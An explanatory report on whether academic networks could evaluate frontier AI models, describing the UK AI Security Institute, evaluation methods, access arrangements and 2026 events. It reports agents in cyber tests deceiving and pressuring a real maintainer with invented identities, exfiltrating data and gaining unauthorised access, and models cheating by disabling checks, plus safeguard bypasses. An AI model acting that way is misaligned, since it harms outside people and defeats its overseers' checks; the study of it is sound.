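# Can distributed academic networks evaluate frontier AI models without central compute?

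## What a dangerous-capability evaluation needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. These evaluations matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. Developers test their frontier models before release, and since late 2023 governments have been setting up institutes to test them independently. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

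Many countries have no such institute but have universities with security researchers, biologists and some computing power. Whether those universities could share the work of an evaluation depends on what it involves.

### From a threat to a task

Evaluators start by describing the harm: who would attack whom, by what steps, and which steps a model might make easier. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for developers, calls this stage risk modelling, which the Commission's glossary defines as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. State evaluators have an advantage here because, as AISI noted in October 2024, they can use national security information in their tests.

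Evaluators then turn the pathway into a task that a model can attempt and a grader can mark. For cyberattacks, this is often a cyber range, a simulated computer network. In one range AISI built, a complete attack on a company takes 32 steps, and the score is the number a model completes on its own. GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8, each with a budget of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

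Evaluators have no convenient simulation for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A good score on virology questions shows that the model knows virology, but concluding that it could help make a weapon requires further argument. A human uplift study comes closer because it measures whether people with the model do better at a task than people with, say, an internet search. Such a study needs participants, specialists and sometimes a laboratory, all of which universities have.

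Common guidance is least detailed for the hardest tests. In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US, the EU and Kenya, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers existing tests that a computer can grade, which the members expect new evaluators to run first. It doesn't cover uplift studies, how to build new tests or how to interpret results, and it mostly refers readers to other documents for tests of AI agents, which act over many steps with tools. A university group could follow it closely and still have to work out most of a dangerous-capability evaluation for itself.

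### Access to the model

Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model. To test a closed model, an evaluator needs the developer's agreement and normally works through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible access arrangements into three levels.

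| Access | What the evaluator gets | Tests it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning | Question sets, cyber ranges, uplift studies, attempts to get round safeguards | Results depend heavily on how well the evaluator prompts the model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output token, and further training on the evaluator's own data | More precise estimates from fewer runs; tests of what the model can do after harmful retraining | Outsiders may be able to infer parts of the model's design |
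| White-box | The weights and other internals in full | Searches for hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance; direct changes to the model's internal states | The greatest risk of theft or reverse engineering |

Most of the tests that governments ask for, including cyber ranges, can run with black-box access to the right version of the model. On the public version, a refusal can look like an inability, and request limits can leave too few runs for a reliable figure. Evaluators need a version without the training that makes the model refuse and with the developer's filters switched off, and getting it depends more on trust than on computing power.

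Developers can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that an API can let an evaluator inspect a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas that the machine's operator cannot read, may be another option. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

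The labels are less settled than they look in the table. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but puts a model's raw reasoning in the grey-box level, whereas Charnock and colleagues put it in the black-box level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category, "outside-the-box", for custom retraining and for model versions that do not refuse requests. An agreement to give universities "grey-box access" therefore settles very little unless it lists what they can access.

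Evaluators also need enough time with the model. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025, and that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. A short deadline would limit a network more than a single team in one building if the network spent the first few days dividing up the work.

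### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful attack sets a lower bound on a model's capability. Elicitation matters because a failure may only mean that the evaluator gave up too early.

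The International Network recommends that evaluators split the test items into three sets before starting. They explore by hand on two to five items, adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, and look at the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Without the split, evaluators can end up fitting the prompts to the same questions that produce the reported result.

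An evaluator's funding matters because it limits how many tokens the model may use on each attempt. In its cyber tests, AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimated the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the best models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator with the smaller budget would have reported a much less capable model and could not have detected the mistake from the score alone.

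More tokens do not always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. More tokens helped most when an agent could check its own work, for example by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting capability as a curve against compute used. This is useful for a poorly funded evaluator, which can honestly report a curve that was still rising when the money ran out, though such a curve cannot support a claim that the model is safe.

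How much elicitation an evaluation needs depends partly on the attacker. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as requiring elicitation to match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. A test that simulates a lone amateur can therefore stop much earlier than one that simulates a state.

### Scoring and reporting

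Evaluators start with small trial runs to catch faults, then run the full test several times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Some tasks have a clear criterion for success, such as finding a hidden piece of data. A second model often grades open-ended answers, and people have to check a sample of its grades.

A high score can also be false, because models sometimes look up answers online, disable checks they would have failed, or find solution files left in the test environment. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts, using software to pick out suspicious ones, which requires skilled staff more than hardware.

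The result then has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a developer who can delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings feed into its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. The European Commission can go further from 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them begin, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A university consortium has no such channel unless a government or a developer gives it one. It could publish instead, but publication is poorly suited to a finding that explains how to carry out an attack.

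### Three uses of computing

An evaluation uses computing for three purposes, and they need different machines.

- **Running the model.** Every prompt and every step of an agent's work uses specialised chips. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time the task would take a person: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.
- **Running the test environment.** A cyber range is a set of virtual machines on a simulated network, and a question set needs little more than a script and storage for the logs. Ordinary servers or a rented cloud account will do.
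- **Further training or inspection of the weights.** Retraining a model, or recording its internal activity while it works, needs chips with room for the model and a good deal of working data besides.

A closed model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, whoever evaluates it. A central institute with its own cluster sends requests through the API just as a university would, and any retraining the developer permits normally happens on the developer's or cloud company's machines too. The evaluator provides the test environment and pays for tokens unless the developer waives the charge. Testing closed models without central compute is therefore close to normal practice, and the scarce resources are permission, time and money for long runs.

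Evaluators need nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, but they must supply all three kinds of computing themselves, using chips they own, borrow or rent. Commercial hosts will run such a model for a fee, which covers the first kind of computing but usually not the third. Either way, evaluators have to check that the model they are testing matches the one its developer released. The International Network warns that faulty settings, or compressing the weights to save memory, can make the model weaker, and that the risk is greatest when evaluators host it themselves. The Network advises comparing a few early results with published scores.

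### Three ways to organise the work

In a centralised design, one body has the staff, model access, computing and secure facilities. In a hub-and-spoke network, a small coordinating office assigns evaluation work to universities and other institutions. The office can negotiate with developers and send biology tests to one laboratory and cyber-range tests to another. In a federated consortium, the institutions keep their own staff and equipment and evaluate models together under common rules, without a central authority. A developer then negotiates with several institutions, or with one that they have all authorised to sign.

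Early experience with government institutes gives only a rough idea of the trade-offs between building new bodies and adapting existing ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) found that institutes built from scratch, especially Britain's, tended to start faster, while those adapted from existing bodies could draw on established expertise. Singapore was an exception, because it adapted an existing centre and still produced results early. Differences in funding account for some of the gap, since Britain had committed £100 million and the United States $10 million.

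*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, expected collaboration to save money by removing duplicate research, but also to require staff time and capacity. It also described a US consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other bodies, formed to develop guidance and test methods. Developers had made their commitments to collaborate on model tests with the government institute rather than the consortium.

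### Four requirements for a credible assessment

An evaluation first needs **adequate elicitation**, because without it a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety. An outsider should be able to see which version of the model the evaluators had, what tools and token budget they gave it, and whether its performance was still improving when they stopped. Together, several universities may try more approaches than one team, but they may also split a modest budget into portions too small to show anything.

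**Security** has to cover the model, the test and the outside world. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk from outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the project ends. More sites mean more accounts to protect. The Commission's glossary describes non-state attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation, which is more than most university departments prepare for. Private test questions also need protection, since a model trained on them will score too high. The model can also do damage itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that used their internet access during a cyber test to target real people and organisations.

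**Reproducibility**, in the EU code, means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. Expecting identical results is unrealistic because a model's answers vary from run to run, even at settings meant to remove chance. Evaluators need to keep full logs and record the exact model version and every setting, and the developer has to keep that version available. A network is well suited to this because one member can repeat another's test. Secrecy makes this harder, but the code accepts a confidential release of data and methods to the EU's AI Office as one way to show reproducibility.

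**Independence** from the developer, under the same code, means having no financial, operational or management dependence on it and reaching conclusions free of its control. A university laboratory that depends on a developer's grants would struggle to meet that standard. Independence of method matters too, because an evaluator who only repeats the developer's tests will miss whatever those tests miss. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists it among the benefits of outside assessment. Access to closed models is a harder problem because, as Brundage and colleagues describe, it still depends on the developer's discretion. An institute or a federation that publishes an unwelcome finding may not get the next model unless the law gives it a right of access.

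## The UK AI Security Institute: evaluation by one central body

AISI is the leading example of a centralised design. It is a research organisation inside the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its own staff test models before and after release. In April 2026 it published its best-known evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Three months later, agents in another of its cyber tests took hostile action against people who had no connection to the test.

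### Staff, money and computing

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to set up what became the institute, the department had one AI researcher. Within a year AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and its website now lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI's total government backing at £360 million. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

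AISI recruits from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led a team at OpenAI. Below the senior leaders, the maximum salary is £145,000 a year. Few universities pay researchers that much, but AI companies offer far more, and The New York Times reports that many of the staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. AISI therefore can't be competing on pay alone, and access to unreleased models is probably a large part of what else it offers. A university network wouldn't have to compete on pay alone either, but it would need something else to attract staff.

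The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing, but universities run the machines. *AI Research Resource* (2026), a government guidance page, lists two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, which also serve academic researchers and companies. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, start-ups backed by that fund can each receive up to a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI (a GPU hour is one hour on one specialised chip). AISI therefore has priority on shared machines, but it is not known to have central compute in the strict sense of a large cluster that one evaluating body owns or has reserved for itself.

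AISI does not appear to have published how much of its testing uses Isambard-AI. Its testing of closed models probably uses the supercomputer very little, because those models run elsewhere and a cyber range needs only ordinary servers. AISI's research platform is at least partly in the cloud, since in July 2026 AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to search it for cloud misconfigurations. Isambard-AI would be more useful for testing open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, and for research that involves retraining a model or studying its internals.

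AISI pays outsiders to do some of its research. Its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, announced 60 projects in February 2026 and had £27 million from AISI and its partners. The arrangement resembles a hub-and-spoke network, except that AISI does not outsource its tests of unreleased models.

### What its place in government allows

AISI can use classified information in its tests that few outside evaluators could lawfully see. The UK government says the institute works closely with the defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber threats. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) also describes exercises and briefings with national security partners to prepare for new capabilities. AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot judge how much the classified material affects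 a result.

AISI describes itself as a trusted testing partner, a role that also lets it switch off the developers' filters during a test. Because it is in direct contact with developers, they can act on its findings. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, and according to Beaumont its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. In May 2026 The New York Times described a team that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

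Accounts differ on how much developers disclose to AISI. Its website mentions privileged access to their "development approaches", but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be true if some companies discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details, but neither account suggests AISI routinely sees a model's training data or weights.

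AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit one for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The previous month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation (*UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, eWeek, 2026). AISI has no more legal right to an unreleased model than a university does, but it has had far more success in getting access because developers trust it and have reasons to stay on good terms with the British government.

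### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its results six days after the announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". AISI sorts these challenges into four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It gave Mythos Preview five runs at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two higher ones. On expert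 tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Each of those challenges tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack chains many steps across several machines. AISI therefore also used "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

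| Result on "The Last Ones" | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 3 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, so an evaluator who stopped there would have missed more than a third of what the model could do. Even 100 million tokens were too few to find the limit of Mythos Preview, which was still making progress when it ran out.

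Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack. Its success rate is still very uncertain, because a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow this range, and another laboratory could run them if it had the same model and an identical copy of the test.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, few of the usual defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed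 against well-defended ones. AISI planned to build harder ranges. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest models had beaten the hardest of them by December 2026.

Little in this design required a national institute, since a university security group could build such a range and rent the servers. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would use up to a billion tokens for one model on one range, which the university would have to pay for or the developer would have to provide for free. But a university could not have obtained the model in April 2026. To publish anything useful within six days, it would also have needed a finished range and results from earlier models to compare against.

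### The incident of 25–28 July 2026

In late July, AISI ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two. The models had internet access in all 122 runs, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the runs, AISI later identified 19 actions that went beyond the task and affected the outside world.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer, a real person, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful or deceptive messages to other people. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

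Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left, so these figures are a weak basis for estimating how often Mythos 5 would behave this way.

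The actions began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models under test and briefed the NCSC, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. It then searched all 122 runs with software and expert readers, and worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left there. AISI published its account on 4 August.

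Developers had disclosed failures of their own a few days earlier. OpenAI's, in July 2026, involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, and later added a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traced all four to evaluations built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet.

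Anthropic first searched for these cases in about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three. This search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A university consortium could not have run such a search if its records were incomplete or kept in a different form at each site.

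### Causes and changes

Most of AISI's explanations for the July incident concern decisions made before the runs began. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already restricted network access closely in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges. AISI monitored its systems in general but did not monitor the evaluation itself as it ran.

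The task was also faulty. In some runs, the prompt misled the agent into concluding that no solution existed within the permitted limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive methods, but it does not blame the incident on this fault alone, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people or to use the internet only for tools, because it had not thought this clearly necessary for models trained to respect such limits.

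An explicit rule might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation for AISI in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. In separate simulations that AISI reported in September, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so an evaluator cannot expect the problem to disappear with the next model.

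In its own summary of that investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident, and promised three changes before it would restart them:

- **Internet access.** AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges. Evaluators now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default.
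- **Monitoring.** New software watches an evaluation while it runs and can flag or block an action that goes beyond the task.
- **Design.** Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do if it did. They also check that the intended solution works.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that all three were in place by 1 October. Several AISI teams had worked on them with support from the NCSC. AISI called this the first phase and resumed most of its evaluations. The same month, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

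Tighter controls could make a test less realistic, since a real attacker can use the internet. If agents need the connection mainly to download tools, an evaluator can keep most of the realism by putting copies of those tools inside the range. The evaluator should publish any remaining loss of realism with the result, because a model that scores badly without the internet might do better with it.

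### One security team or many

The speed of the response is the best argument for leaving such tests to a body with its own security team. AISI's security staff noticed the traffic, the evaluators could interpret it within minutes, and one organisation had the authority to stop every run and shut off the models, and could also call on the NCSC. A university department might have learned of the attack from GitHub or the project's maintainer. In a federated consortium, one site might have spotted the problem while the others went on running the same range.

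None of this prevented the attack. When the alert came, the agents had been active since the weekend, and people outside AISI stopped the most serious attempts. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public became suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls and depended on human vigilance.

AISI had also studied containment. In March 2026 it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which they run. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had identified the organisation running the test and one of the operators, despite countermeasures. AISI had given the agents in July internet access, so they did not try to break out of the sandbox. It had chosen that setting for weaker models and kept it, although it had the expertise to see the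 danger.

It is not clear that more money would have helped. The failures were a permissive network setting, a faulty prompt and monitoring designed for another purpose. Anthropic, which has far greater resources, overlooked one of its own incidents for seven months. Outside review might have helped more, because a second laboratory asked to approve the range before use could have questioned the internet access or found the error in the prompt. A central institute could also arrange such a review, but a consortium with common rules could make it routine.

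Concentration also meant that one failure interrupted all of AISI's riskiest cyber tests for about two months. A network could have continued testing at other sites if they did not have the same fault. But they might well have had it, because universities would share cyber ranges to save money, and Anthropic's four incidents show how one supplier's mistake can affect several evaluations.

The incident is a strong argument for requiring live monitoring at every site and a single authority that can stop any test, but a weaker argument for having only one site. Tests that combine disabled safeguards with an internet connection are dangerous enough to confine to very few places, and most universities should not run them. Running the same tests on a range with no connection to outside networks is much less risky. Universities without a security team on duty could still build ranges, check tasks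 and read transcripts.

### What a university site would need

The requirements below apply AISI's revised practice to a university that wants to run cyber tests on a model with its safeguards off. The requirements for local copies of tools and a network-wide stop button go slightly beyond what AISI has described.

| Requirement | In practice | Could a network share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network controls | No internet access by default; a written reason for each exception; local copies of the tools an agent needs | Yes, one member can maintain the settings for all |
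| Isolation | Test machines that cannot reach the rest of the campus network | No, each site has to build and test its own |
| Live monitoring | Software that can block an action, and a person who can end the run at night or at a weekend | Yes, with a rota, if the person on duty can stop runs at every site |
| Task checks | Proof that the intended solution works; a prompt that states the limits | Yes, another member can try the task first |
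| Control of model access | A way to cut off every user at once | Yes, if a coordinating office holds the accounts |
| Records | Complete logs in a common, searchable format | Yes |
| Incident response | Staff who can trace what an agent did; agreed contacts at the developer, the national cyber agency and major online platforms | Partly, since local staff have to secure the machines |

Much of the software is already free. AISI has released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and a sandboxing toolkit. In June 2026, it also released parts of the research stack it uses for its own tests. Several other national institutes use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Staffing is the expensive part, because an agent can work through the weekend and somebody has to be available to stop it. Sharing that duty across a consortium would cost less than staffing it at every university,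 but each university would have to let an outsider shut down its machines without asking first.

A developer would also want evidence that the controls work before it switched off a model's safeguards for a dozen campuses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for private firms that evaluate models for critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify those that meet them. If universities could be certified in the same way, a developer wouldn't have to inspect each site itself. AISI would need a wider mandate from the government for this role.

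## The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models: who may test a closed model

AISI needs a developer's agreement to test a closed model, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could override such an agreement. In June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models. In September, Anthropic released another model without first giving it to AISI. A university has less bargaining power than AISI, so both events affect what a network could test.

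### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could provide either model to a foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

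A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 became available again only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for others.

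The order followed a test by outside researchers at Amazon, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a routine comparison with older models would have shown before 12 June how little the bypass added.

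The department often uses such unpublished letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular dealings, such as selling chipmaking equipment to a specific Chinese customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this letter was unprecedented in its breadth and in treating API access as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

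With OpenAI, the government made a request instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that a government can now have a model withdrawn from an API at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy for the customer. They add that China could restrict its own developers' future models in the same way. An evaluator in a third country could therefore lose access to a model halfway through a test and be unable to finish or repeat it.

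### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable US organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

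Anthropic has not said why it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar access restriction, so the limiting of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations does not explain the decision. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after AISI's incident in July, which may have contributed. British officials suspected that US developers were aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

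That explanation became more plausible later in the month. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to a Politico report that Kelly summarises, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either GPT-6 Astra was an exception or US authorities had already tested it before AISI did.

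By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again share unreleased models with AISI.

US testing would not have fully replaced AISI's. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI and called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent". On 9 September, Anthropic did promise "wide-ranging access" to another outside evaluator, an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Evidently, an evaluator can get deep access without being a large government body.

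### What an access agreement covers

CAISI reached its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had also renegotiated the two older agreements. AISI also has agreements with developers, and all of these agreements are voluntary.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed description of what the two institutes receive. The institutes tested safeguards before release and received versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic also gave them documents on how its safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and the scores that its filters assigned during tests. At critical times the teams were in touch every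 day. The testers found one way round the safeguards serious enough that Anthropic restructured them.

Public descriptions of the agreements contain much less about confidentiality, publication and liability. The last column below lists terms that a university contract might contain. They are based mainly on the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, but the terms on publication and paying for damage are this report's additions.

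| Term | What is known of access for CAISI and AISI | What a university contract might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access at several stages of development, before and after release | Fixed dates, and accounts that expire automatically |
| Safeguards | Versions with full, partial or no safeguards | A list of the people who may use an unprotected version |
| Depth of access | Outputs, filter scores and internal documents | A list of every tool and type of data, since "grey-box" is too vague |
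| Confidentiality | Few public details | Rules for storing transcripts and deleting data; a deadline for telling the developer about a dangerous finding |
| Publication | AISI published its Mythos Preview results within six days of the model's announcement | A time limit on the developer's review, and no veto over the conclusions |
| Liability | Few public details | Protection for good-faith research, and a decision on who pays if a test causes damage |

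Publication matters more to a university than to a government institute, because academics build their careers on published work and a doctoral student cannot easily submit a secret thesis. The institute can still brief ministers on a result it has to withhold from publication.

Some of the terms of US government testing are secret too. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework under which developers could give federal agencies access to their models for up to 30 days. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported that the test metrics and reporting requirements remained undisclosed. Organisations on the left and the right have asked the administration to publish the framework. Until it does, new evaluators can't copy the framework's terms or check whether a developer is offering them worse ones.

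An agreement can also give evaluators computing power. As the June dispute ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. A university without similar terms would have to pay for every token.

### A legal right to test

In June, the US government used its export powers to prevent access to Anthropic's models. AISI would need a different power to compel a developer to grant access, and it does not have that power.

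Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

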